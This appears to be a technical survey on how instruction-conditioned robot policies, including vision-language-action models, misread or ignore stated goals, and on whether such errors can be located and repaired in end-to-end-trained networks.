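# Locating and repairing misread goals in models trained end to end

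## What is a goal-interpretation error, and which parts of a model could hold it?

A goal-conditioned policy is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that chooses actions from two inputs: an observation of its surroundings and a goal that someone supplies while it runs. The goal can be a target position, a picture of the desired end state, or a sentence such as "put the scissors in the drawer". In the last case the policy is instruction-conditioned. One network can then serve many tasks, because the user changes the task by changing the goal and leaves the network alone. The simplest way to write such a policy is

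*a* = *f*(*s*, *e*(*g*))

where *s* is the observation, *g* the stated goal and *a* the action. The goal encoder *e* turns the goal into vectors, lists of numbers that the rest of the network can work with. The policy proper, *f*, turns those vectors and the observation into an action.

A goal-interpretation error occurs when a system could do what the user asked but acts on a different reading of the stated goal. For example, a robot told to put away the scissors may have made this error if it puts away the can opener instead, whereas reaching for the scissors and dropping them is a grasping failure. In the notation above, the system's actions *f*(*s*, *e*(*g*)) match, over a range of situations, the actions that would be right for some other goal *g*′. The definition also requires evidence that the network can carry out *g*, such as success when the user words the request differently. Without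 that evidence, the robot might have chosen the can opener because it was the only object in the scene that it could pick up.

Some robot tests already score the two kinds of failure separately. In the Physical Intelligence paper *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) set five objects in front of a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen and told it to move one of them. They counted how often it chose the right object and how often it put that object in the right place. They also placed the target farther away than the other objects, so that a policy unable to interpret the command would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. A low score for choice of object can still have more than one cause, because a network can also encode an instruction correctly and then ignore it.

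*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, gave the first experimental demonstrations of a closely related failure, in agents that had no goal input. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Some were trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent outside its training conditions keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the one its reward expressed. The formal definition requires that reward in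 the new environment be low, and that the agent's path be more probable under a model of something pursuing a reward than under a model of a mechanism with no objective. The agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. These two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even in this small game it is a simplification to speak of a single "learned goal".

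Telling an agent its goal does not always remove the ambiguity. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the same game by having it imitate an expert's recorded play, and gave it the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin." The coin again lay at the far right in every training level. In test levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent often failed to collect it. The recordings fit the goal of reaching the end of the level just as well as the stated one, and the agent behaved as if that were its goal.

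A poster on the work by Kim and colleagues points to the reason, which is that the instruction never varies within one task. If *g* is the same in every training example, *e*(*g*) is always the same vector *c*, and *f*(*s*, *c*) is in effect a function of the observation alone. Training then does nothing to make *f* depend on *c*, so the instruction need not affect the network's output.

The encoder is unlikely to be the cause of this, because Kim and colleagues kept its pretrained weights fixed and trained only a few small layers on top of it, together with the policy. The recordings therefore could not have altered how the encoder represents the word "coin". The researchers also built an alternative agent that received, instead of the constant text vector, a score recomputed at every step for how well the current image matched the instruction. It performed similarly in training and better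 in the test levels. In a variant with a blue gem as the target and a new sentence to match, the text-conditioned agent reached 64% of a specialist agent's success rate and the alternative reached 77%. The 64% overstates how far the agent followed the sentence, because a character that ignores an object will sometimes run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen in CoinRun if the coin were invisible.

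More varied training also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. These remedies all change the data or the signal that the policy receives during training. To repair the part of a finished network that reads the goal, one must first identify that part, and which part it is depends on how the designers built the network.

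### The goal-reading part in three architectures

The text-conditioned agent in the coin experiment comes closest to the formula. A separate, pretrained encoder turns the sentence into vectors, and a policy network receives them alongside an encoding of the image. The text vectors don't depend on the image. Here, "the goal-reading part" means a module with its own weights and an output that an engineer can record, compare or replace. Even with this separation, the coin experiment shows that a policy can receive a good vector and not use it.

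Most current robot policies that follow instructions are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. Their designers usually start from a vision-language model pretrained on pictures and text from the web. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) write a VLA as a single distribution over actions, given the images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. That expression contains no *e*, so dividing the network into a goal encoder and a policy is a hypothesis about what it learned.

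Many VLAs do have two distinct parts, a backbone and an action expert. The backbone is the vision-language model, which takes in the images and the instruction. The action expert is a smaller network that turns the backbone's internal vectors into movements. In π0.5, the backbone has 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) and the action expert has 300 million. The expert starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a sequence of 50 actions. The two parts have separate parameters and interact only in the attention layers, where a network updates each vector with information from others. Information passes from the backbone's vectors to the expert's, but not back. Because the two parts run in parallel through 18 layers, there is no single point where a finished interpretation of the goal passes from the backbone to the expert.

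π0.5 has a further complication. Before it moves, the model writes itself a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and the movement then depends on that text. With *ℓ* for the user's instruction, *ℓ̂* for the subtask and *o* for the observation, Black and colleagues factor the model as

π(*a*, *ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*) = π(*a* | *o*, *ℓ̂*) · π(*ℓ̂* | *o*, *ℓ*)

A misreading can therefore occur at either of two steps, both performed by the same model. The model may write the wrong subtask, which an engineer can see by printing the text, or it may write the right subtask but move towards the wrong object.

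GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, joins its parts differently. It has 3 billion parameters, including a 2-billion-parameter vision-language backbone, and an action module of 32 layers (NVIDIA, 2026). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), a preprint that compares the model with π0.5, explains how the two parts connect. The backbone first produces a set of vectors from the images and the instruction. The action module then alternates between layers that look up those vectors (cross-attention) and layers that process only its own (self-attention). By default, only every fourth layer looks up the vectors for the words. The goal encoder therefore has a definite output, which is the set of vectors from the backbone. In the first version of the model, that output comes from the 12th layer of the language model, because vectors from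 the middle gave faster and more successful control than those from the end (NVIDIA, 2025, *GR00T N1*). Any later layers of the language model don't affect the robot's behaviour, so there is no point in searching them for a misread goal.

In both models the action expert receives the instruction only through the backbone, and Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that the quality of its language understanding comes entirely from there. This is right as an upper limit, because the expert cannot use a distinction that the backbone has lost, but it may still fail to use one that the backbone has kept. The backbone also processes the words together with the images, so the vectors for "the left plate" can depend on which plates are in view, and the backbone can misread an instruction in one kitchen but not in another. A more accurate formula would therefore be *a* = *f*(*s*, *e*(*g*, *s*)).

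In the remaining design, one language model uses the same weights to read the instruction and to act. Engineers can build a robot policy this way by dividing the range of each joint's movement into intervals and assigning a token, a unit of the model's vocabulary, to each interval. The model then produces actions the way it produces the next words of a text. In this design, "the goal-reading part" can only mean a function spread over shared layers, namely whatever computation turns the words of the request into internal vectors that later steps use. This design is slow. Driess and colleagues report that one such model needs about 750 milliseconds of computation for one second of movement. Engineers added action experts largely to avoid that delay, and an experiment would have to show whether the division between backbone and expert also separates understanding the goal from acting on it.

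### Training, fine-tuning, adapters and freezing

In end-to-end training, developers train all parts of a network together on one final loss, a number that measures how far the output actions are from the desired ones. An algorithm works backwards from the loss and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it. The vectors between input and output have no targets of their own, so if an odd encoding of "bowl" happens to yield good actions on the training data, the loss is low and the encoding stays.

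Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on new, usually narrower data. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, including those that worked well before.

An adapter is a small set of new parameters that developers add to an existing network and train instead of the old ones. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models. It keeps a weight matrix *W*₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the layer computes with *W*₀ + *BA*. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the value in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the adapter has 65,536 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in *W*₀. Although the old weights don't change, the model's old behaviour may, because the added term acts on every input that passes through the layer.

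Freezing means excluding chosen parameters from training so that their values stay fixed. Isaac Sim's *Policy Post-Training (GR00T N1.7)*, a guide for users of NVIDIA's robot simulator, gives a procedure for adapting the model to a new task that freezes the language model and trains the visual part, the connecting layer and the action module. NVIDIA also froze the language component throughout the training of the first GR00T N1, although the paper describes its two modules as "jointly trained end-to-end". A misreading that GR00T N1 acquired during its training on movements therefore cannot lie in the language component's weights. The component's output vectors can still change, because it also receives input from a visual encoder that was trained. Freezing can also hurt performance. When Driess and colleagues froze a whole backbone, including vision, and trained only the new robot-specific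 weights, the policy scored 0% on their tasks.

### What "confined to the goal encoder" can mean

Saying that a misreading is confined to the goal encoder can mean that the fault arises in the encoder, that changing the encoder corrects it, or that such a change alters nothing else. None of these claims implies the others.

The claim about origin is that the encoder's output, *e*(*g*), is already wrong. The request mentions a bowl, but the vectors represent a plate, and *f* responds as it should to a plate. A natural check is to compare these vectors with those for a known-good instruction *g̃*, a rewording of the same request under which the unchanged model succeeds. If the two sets of vectors represent the object differently, the encoder is suspect. If both represent a bowl and the robot still takes the plate under *g*, the error arises later in the model.

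The claim about correction, that some altered encoder *e*′ makes *f*(*s*, *e*′(*g*)) the right action, can hold even when the fault arose outside the encoder. Suppose *f* mishandles one vector for "bowl". An engineer could leave *f* alone and adjust the encoder to produce a vector that *f* handles well, and the robot would then take the bowl. In theory, such a correction exists whenever there is a known-good instruction *g̃*, since one can define *e*′(*g*) to equal *e*(*g̃*). It is much harder to find a change to the weights that has this effect in every scene where the robot might receive the request. If a policy ignores its goal input, as the coin-collecting agent appears largely to have done, changing how the encoder treats the sentence would not help.

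The locality claim is that the correction changes nothing else: *f*(*s*, *e*′(*h*)) = *f*(*s*, *e*(*h*)) for every other instruction *h* and every situation *s*. How hard this is to satisfy depends on what else the architecture uses the same weights for. A separate text encoder also uses them to encode every other sentence that mentions a bowl. A VLA's backbone also uses them to process camera images and, in π0.5, to write the subtasks. In a single language model, the weights that cause the misreading of the bowl also control the arm.

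## Does such an error have a single location when all parts were trained together?

Watching what a policy does cannot settle whether a misreading lies in its goal encoder or in the part that acts. The reason is a short mathematical argument. Take any invertible transformation *T* of the goal vectors, such as a rotation, and apply it to the encoder's output. Then let the policy undo the transformation before it does anything else. The new encoder is *T* ∘ *e* (apply *e*, then *T*), the new policy is *f* ∘ *T*⁻¹, and

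*f*(*s*, *T*⁻¹(*T*(*e*(*g*)))) = *f*(*s*, *e*(*g*))

for every goal and every situation. The old and new networks act identically, mistakes included, although all their goal vectors may differ.

End-to-end training does not distinguish between such networks, because the final loss depends only on the actions. In practice, the starting weights and the training algorithm make some solutions more likely than others, but neither contains information about which job the designers meant each part to do.

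A fixed architecture limits the choice of *T*. If the encoder ends in a matrix *A* and the policy begins with a matrix *B*, any invertible *T* works, since *BA* = (*BT*⁻¹)(*TA*). If a nonlinear step separates them, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, *T* can generally only reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors. Attention layers multiply some of their matrices with no nonlinear step between them, so much of the freedom to choose *T* remains in a VLA.

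### A misread mug

Suppose a robot works at a table with one drinking vessel and one bowl. Its users call the vessel either "cup" or "mug", so both words should send the robot to it. The robot fetches the vessel when they ask for the cup, but the bowl when they ask for the mug. "Cup" is therefore a known-good instruction, and the failure on "mug" is a goal-interpretation error. At least two kinds of network could produce this behaviour.

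| Instruction | Object fetched | Vector in the shared-vector network | Vector in the separate-vector network |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | vessel (correct) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| bowl | bowl (correct) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| mug | bowl (wrong) | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

In the shared-vector network, the encoder maps both "mug" and "bowl" to (0, 1), so the policy cannot respond differently to them. Changing the policy to fetch the vessel when it receives (0, 1) would repair "mug" but break "bowl". Repairing "mug" without breaking "bowl" requires a change to the encoder, such as moving "mug" to (1, 0). This error is therefore located in the encoder. The argument about *T* doesn't change that, because any *T* sends equal vectors to equal vectors, so the encoder in every equivalent network also gives both words the same vector.

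The encoder of the separate-vector network gives each of the three words its own vector, but the policy responds to (0, 0, 1), the vector for "mug", by fetching the bowl. An engineer can move "mug" to (1, 0, 0) in the encoder or change the policy's response to (0, 0, 1). Either change repairs "mug" without affecting the other two words. One could equally blame the policy for responding wrongly to a distinction the encoder preserved, or the encoder for assigning "mug" a vector that means "bowl", because (0, 0, 1) has no meaning apart from what the policy does with it.

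Distances between the vectors don't show where the error is either. The vector for "mug" was originally equally far from those for "cup" and "bowl", but one choice of *T* moves it to (0, 1, 0.1) and leaves the other two in place. "Mug" is then 0.1 away from "bowl" and 1.42 away from "cup", so an engineer who compared the vectors would blame the encoder, even though the robot behaves the same way as before. Comparing a failing instruction's vectors with those of a known-good one therefore needs some care, because the choice of coordinates affects how similar the vectors look, though not whether they differ at all.

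In a deep network, the answer also depends on where the encoder is taken to end. Two words can have distinct vectors after layer 5 and the same vector after layer 12. The same network then counts as separate-vector if the encoder ends at layer 5 and shared-vector if it ends at layer 12. GR00T N1.7 has a natural boundary at the backbone's output, but π0.5 has no natural boundary.

A change can also correct the robot's choice of object but leave it unable to do the task. Suppose some of the vessels are paper cups and others are heavy mugs, too wide for the gripper to close around. The separate-vector network has a grasping component that reads the same goal vectors. On (1, 0, 0) it grips the sides of the vessel, and on (0, 0, 1) it grips a handle. If the engineer moves "mug" to (1, 0, 0), the "cup" vector already known to work for choosing the object, the arm goes to the mug but can't lift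 it because it tries to grip the sides.

Changing how the policy selects its target when given (0, 0, 1) would repair the choice and keep the handle grip. To do the same from the encoder, the engineer would need a vector that both selects the vessel and triggers the handle grip, and training may not have produced one. This is an example of entanglement, where functions share parameters or internal representations, so changing one changes others.

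### Assigning blame among separately trained parts

Engineers had trouble tracing errors to particular components even in systems whose parts they had trained separately. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, examined a program that captioned photographs. A visual detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote 500 candidate sentences from those words alone, and a reranker picked the best one. The researchers paid people to correct one component's output at a time, fed the corrected output back into the system, and asked other people to rate the resulting captions.

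On 1,000 images, raters found 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. Correcting the detector's list of objects raised this to 69.1%, but correcting its list of activities left it at 57.1%. The drop of seven images may be noise, but the corrected words were better and still produced no gain. The language model often could not build a sensible sentence from them. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed that error, the caption got worse because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead.

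Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the most valuable part to improve. Corrections to the reranker raised the share of satisfactory captions to 73.6%, and corrections to all three components together raised it to 86.9%. The experiment measured which repairs help, not which component made the mistake. Nushi and colleagues saw no way to divide the blame for one caption that mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had given the word a low score, the language model had used it anyway, and the reranker had chosen the sentence.

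Their method needs components with clear boundaries and with outputs that people can read and correct. The goal vectors inside a VLA meet neither condition. Joint training adds another difficulty, because a later part can adapt to the quirks of an earlier one while both are still changing.

### What joint training does to a labelled intermediate layer

Concept bottleneck models make this adaptation visible. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. These two parts correspond to a goal encoder and a policy, but here the correct intermediate values are known. A researcher can therefore replace the predicted values with the correct ones and see how the answer changes.

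Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays by way of ten clinical concepts. In some models they trained the two halves independently, the second one on the true concepts. They trained others jointly, on the loss

error in the grade + λ × (error in the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. At λ = 0 this is ordinary end-to-end training.

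For most of the models, overwriting predictions with true values worked well. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale of grades from 0 to 3. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, however, inserting the true concepts slightly increased the error, because the second half had learned to use the first half's own version of the concepts. In the same way, putting a perfectly correct goal encoder into a robot policy trained with a different encoder could make the policy worse. Independent training gave the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly less accurate grades when nobody intervened.

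Part of the explanation is information leakage, meaning that the intermediate values carry information beyond the concepts they stand for. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used the same x-rays but limited each model to one concept. Graders given the true value of that concept had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. A single number labelled "bone spur" must therefore have carried other information about the arthritis.

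Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a cleaner case in which the answer depended on three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, but the model had places for only two. A network given the true values of those two could score 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because it had encoded information about the missing concept in its values for the other two.

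Joint training makes leakage worse by rewarding it, but leakage can also occur when the parts are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues also trained a concept predictor first, independently of the later task, to predict whether an image showed a handwritten 4 or 5, although none of the images they used in training or testing showed either digit. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those predictions. It should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time. The predictor's confidence that a digit is a 4 varies with the digit's shape, and the second network used that variation. Training a goal encoder separately would therefore not ensure that the policy uses its output only for the goal.

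The more recent *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage as the extra information a learned concept carries about the final answer, compared with the true concept. These scores predicted well how models would respond when someone overwrote their concepts. The causes the paper identifies include representations with too much capacity and too little supervision of the concepts. Both apply to a VLA, which has thousands of numbers in which to store its goal vectors and gets no supervision of them. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) adds a small result on policies that act. Inserting the true concepts very slightly lowered the performance of jointly trained agents in a simple cooking game.

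Some researchers now dispute that leakage is a defect. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that could pass on only the listed concepts would be inaccurate. He holds that leakage can coexist with effective corrections, provided that training also minimises the model's error when all its concepts are set to their true values. This seems right. Extra information in the goal vectors need not prevent a repair, but the policy has to respond properly when someone sets those vectors, and ordinary end-to-end training does not train it to do so.

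A low leakage score is not enough to show that a goal encoder is usable either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four model designs, with a single training run for each. One design scored almost zero on leakage but predicted its answers from the image rather than from its concepts. Similarly, the coin-collecting agent's encoder was presumably sound, but the policy made little use of it.

### How modular are trained networks?

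This leaves open how far the functions inside an ordinary network overlap. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a way to measure this. They froze a trained network and learned a mask that keeps the weights needed for one subtask and removes the rest. One of their networks was a tiny goal-conditioned network that added or multiplied two numbers, depending on an extra input that named the operation.

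Addition and multiplication used largely different weights in the middle layers and shared more of them near the input and output. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the shared weights may switch between the operations. If so, the function that reads the goal was among the least separate in the network. When they kept only the weights for addition and asked for multiplication, a simple feedforward network tended to add anyway. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers, a sign that its two operations were more intertwined. They caution that even the separation they found might not prevent interference between tasks.

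They also found that a network that had to compute both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* learned addition twice. After the researchers removed the weights for *a* + *b*, a recurrent network got 2% of those sums right and still got 100% of the *c* + *d* sums. Networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves also had weights specific to particular combinations of words. When the researchers trained a mask on examples in which "jump" never occurred with other words, it removed almost half of the recurrent network's output-layer weights for the jump move. A robot policy might similarly misread "mug" in one place for "pick up the mug" and in another for "put the spoon in the mug", and an engineer who corrected one error would leave the other.

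These networks were small, and the method looked for functions in separate sets of weights. But a network can keep two functions separate without giving each its own weights or neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, therefore search for a transformation of a network's activations that gives each function its own group of coordinates. They test for double dissociation, a standard from the study of brain damage. Removing the first group must impair one task and spare the other, and removing the second group must do the reverse.

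They applied it to recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, and scored the separation with an index that increases with selective damage and decreases with collateral damage. In one type of network, removing individual neurons gave a score of 0.00. Rotating the coordinates first raised the score to 0.37, and a more general invertible transformation raised it to 0.47. The freedom to choose *T* makes the location of an error ambiguous, but here it also made it possible to find a description in which the functions can be separated.

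The result is encouraging for repair, but it comes from an October 2026 preprint and an easy case. The two tasks were to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus and to say which of two stimuli was stronger, and Saha and colleagues chose them because they share no computation. Reading a goal and acting on it share a great deal of computation, since the action depends on the reading. For vision and language models, the researchers checked only whether similar inputs lay close together in the right coordinates, and did not remove anything to see what would fail.

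Dividing the architecture into modules doesn't guarantee that an error has a single location, because separate modules don't necessarily acquire meaningful separate functions, as Rossigneux (2026) points out in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. Developers can encourage separation during training, as *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) did with a penalty that favours sparse weights, but this doesn't help someone repairing a finished model.

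### Approximate separation

An engineer whose robot fetches the wrong object can reasonably reply that a repair may still be possible. The argument about *T* shows that the same behaviour has many descriptions, but some changes to the network may still be better than others, and one can ask what a given change does under each description. The repair doesn't have to be exact, either. It would be enough for a change to the goal-reading part to correct "mug" while keeping the success rate on other instructions within its usual variation from run to run. Such a change can exist even in a network that is somewhat entangled.

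Experiments are needed to tell whether such an error has a single location in a particular policy. A double dissociation would be good evidence that it does. Disturbing the supposed goal-reading part should change which object the robot goes to without making its grasp less reliable. Disturbing the movement part should spoil the grasp without changing which object the robot chooses. The experiment has to score object choice and grasping separately, as the kitchen tests of π0.5 did.

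A more direct test is to replace the misread vectors with vectors from an instruction the model is known to read correctly. If the robot then completes the whole task, the rest of the network can work with a corrected goal. If the robot does worse, as the weakly supervised x-ray model did when given the true concepts, the later parts have adapted to the encoder's errors and would have to change too.

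A repair should also work on scenes and sentences that weren't used to make it, because networks can store the same function several times. Someone who corrects "pick up the mug" should also test "put the spoon in the mug" and check that the model still responds to requests for the bowl as it did before. Finally, a weight edit in the goal-reading part should be compared with an edit of the same size elsewhere. If editing the action expert works just as well and does no more damage, the goal encoder is a convenient place for the repair, but the error has no single location.

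## Was the goal misread, or read correctly and then overruled?

Before repairing the part of a network that reads the goal, an engineer has to check that this part made the mistake. In the mug example, the robot's choice of object depended only on the words. A real policy also sees the scene, and the scene alone can determine what it does. If every training recording made at that table ended with the bowl in the gripper, the robot may fetch the bowl whatever its users ask for, even when *e*("mug") is the right vector for sending it to the mug. Retraining the encoder on "mug" would not help, because the encoder made no error.

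When a network reads the goal correctly but the goal is then overruled, its behavior looks the same as if it had misread the goal. Telling the two apart takes evidence about whether the network represents the right goal internally and whether that information affects the action.

### Sorting failures by eye

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) give a broad count of how such policies fail. They tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA based on the open-source model OpenVLA, on a set of tasks called LIBERO-90. LIBERO is a family of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, and most of the experiments below use part of it. Both models had already been fine-tuned on 40 other LIBERO tasks, so the instructions were new to them but the scenes were not.

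LIBERO-90 has 90 tasks and 74 distinct instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the instructions, and π0.5 on 60. One annotator reviewed all 133 failing instruction-model pairs, marked the key frame of the failure in each, and assigned each pair to one of four types.

| Type of failure | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Chooses the wrong target when the instruction describes it by relative position | 47% | 50% |
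| Perception failure | Chooses the wrong object when the instruction names it directly | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but moves too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

For each model, about 72% of the failing instructions led to a wrong target, but these may not all be misread goals. When the instruction mentioned "the middle bowl" of a row on the table, a policy took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. This looks like a misreading because a consistent rule would explain it, but a policy that had only learned to take that bowl in that scene would do the same. A robot that takes a can when asked for the milk may have failed to recognise the milk, or it may have fetched the can because it had often done so in training. The annotator separated task misunderstanding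 from perception failure by the wording of the instruction, which doesn't show what happened inside the network.

Kwon and colleagues also asked which failures a person could correct with one sentence, without changing the policy's weights. A person watches a failed attempt and writes, for example, that the hand should move down more between the first and second seconds. The policy never receives this sentence. A separate language model, GPT-5 mini, converts it into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds the resulting offset to the policy's movements during that window. An offset can lower the hand, but it cannot specify "the other bowl", so the method applies only to execution misalignment, where the robot already has the right target.

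In simulation, these corrections recovered 65 of π0.5's 139 failures on tasks from its fine-tuning and 33 of 328 on LIBERO-90. The researchers then moved the base of a real arm so that it kept missing its grasps. One sentence for each failing run of ten trials raised its successes from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30 in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 of 30 with a new one. Successes at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 of 30. The simulated results lack a comparison with trying again without a correction. An offset can also cause failures in attempts that would have succeeded. On one microwave task, it turned 5 of 9 failures into successes but 8 of 41 successes into failures.

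Correcting the policy in words seems to work less well. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected failed simulated attempts by five VLAs, used a vision-language model to write a correction for each, and appended it to the original instruction. Of 390 failures by three general-purpose models, 12.8% became successes with the correction, 11.8% with a version whose advice was reversed, and 28.2% with a plain retry using new random noise. The retries had an advantage because the corrected attempts kept the noise from the failed attempt. The comparison with reversed advice avoids this problem, and it showed no statistically clear difference for any of the five models. So if a robot fails to respond to a clearer sentence, the encoder may still have read the sentence correctly.

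### Changing the request and keeping the scene

A better test holds the scene fixed and changes only what the user asks for. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoded but Not in Control*, using LIBERO-Object, where a robot arm has to put a grocery item into a basket. Each of the ten scenes contains six objects, and the training instruction for a scene always names the same one. The researchers asked for one of the others instead. The new target was visible, within reach and present in the training data, so there was no obvious reason the robot couldn't handle it.

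They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video as well as movements. They also tested the VLAs on six real scenes. The table shows how often each policy made a committed attempt at an object, and how often it completed the task with that object.

| Setting | Model | Attempted original object | Attempted requested object | Completed task with original object | Completed task with requested object |
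|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 86.5% | 13.0% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 96.5% | 1.3% | 90.9% | 0.5% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 98.3% | 0.5% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 96.3% | 1.8% | 84.4% | 1.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 80.8% | 10.8% | 74.2% | 5.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 94.2% | 4.2% | 90.8% | 3.3% |

The policies went to the object named in the scene's training instruction and usually handled it well. A standard test would have scored the same movements as successes, because its instruction would have named that same object.

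The instruction did have some effect. When Jiang and colleagues kept the original task in LIBERO-Object but replaced the names of objects with random nouns, π0.5's success rate fell only from 98.2% to 96.6%. When they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, it fell to 64.9%. The effect was much larger in LIBERO-Goal, where one scene serves many tasks. There the success rate fell from 98.0% to 81.5% with random nouns and to 11.7% with an unrelated sentence. The researchers also read out provisional movements from the policies' intermediate layers and found that a new request changed them, but they measured only the size of the change, not whether it pointed towards the new target.

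They then trained linear probes on the vectors for the instruction's words in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning. The network therefore still encoded the name of the right object while the arm went to the wrong one.

### Why decodable information may go unused

A probe can show that a network's vectors contain a piece of information, but not that the later layers use it. Suppose a vector has two entries, (*t*, *c*), where *t* identifies the requested object and *c* identifies the scene, and the policy's action depends only on *c*. A probe can learn to read *t* perfectly, even though changing *t* would not change what the robot does.

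These probes were also given an easy test. They were applied at the positions of the instruction's own words, where the vector for "butter" starts out as an encoding of the word "butter". If a probe can recover the word several layers later, the network still encodes it. For the layers and objects tested, this rules out the shared-vector error, in which two requests become indistinguishable. It doesn't show that the network connected the word with the packet of butter on the table, which a robot's goal encoder has to do.

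Jiang and colleagues looked for the missing influence by estimating how much each kind of input contributes to the action module through attention. In π0.5, the words accounted for 25.6% to 27.9% of the total on LIBERO, about 1.7% on another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, and 9.7% on the real robot. In GR00T N1.7, the shares were 18.5% to 23.4%, about 12%, and 13.5%, respectively. These shares are hard to interpret because a small contribution can still determine the choice between two objects. The backbone also processes words and images together, so some of the instruction's content may reach the action module through the image vectors.

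Fine-tuning also reorganised the vectors for the instruction. The researchers broke these vectors down into 12 components and measured how much of each component's variation only the scene could explain and how much only the requested object could explain. After fine-tuning, all 12 had shifted towards the scene in every layer they analysed from the second onwards. This fits the robots' behaviour, but Jiang and colleagues say that their analyses do not establish what causes the failure. Establishing the cause requires intervening on the network.

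### The scene as a second goal

Policies can learn to rely on the scene because it often reveals the task in the training data. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without showing it the instructions. On 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. On LIBERO-Object it did slightly better than the full model, at 99.6% against 98.8%. Of the four groups of LIBERO tasks tested, it did far worse only on LIBERO-Goal, at 9.8% against 97.4%, because the image doesn't reveal which of several tasks the user wants. Another model without instructions, trained on recordings of real robots, almost never succeeded on SimplerEnv, a benchmark whose simulated scenes look different from those recordings.

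The researchers explain the reliance on the scene with an inequality from information theory. With *s* for what the robot sees, *g* for the instruction and *a* for the action, it reads

*I*(*g*; *a* | *s*) ≤ *H*(*g* | *s*)

The left-hand side measures how strongly the instruction and the action are related beyond what the scene explains. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If each scene only ever appears with one instruction, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too. The coin-collecting agent is the extreme case because its instruction never varied.

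The inequality shows only that the training data give a model no reason to use the instruction. Lian and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a model cannot then learn to depend on it, because a network that starts from a pretrained language model may use it anyway. The drop from 98.2% to 64.9% when π0.5 received an unrelated sentence in LIBERO-Object suggests such a dependence, although a strange sentence may also simply disturb the network.

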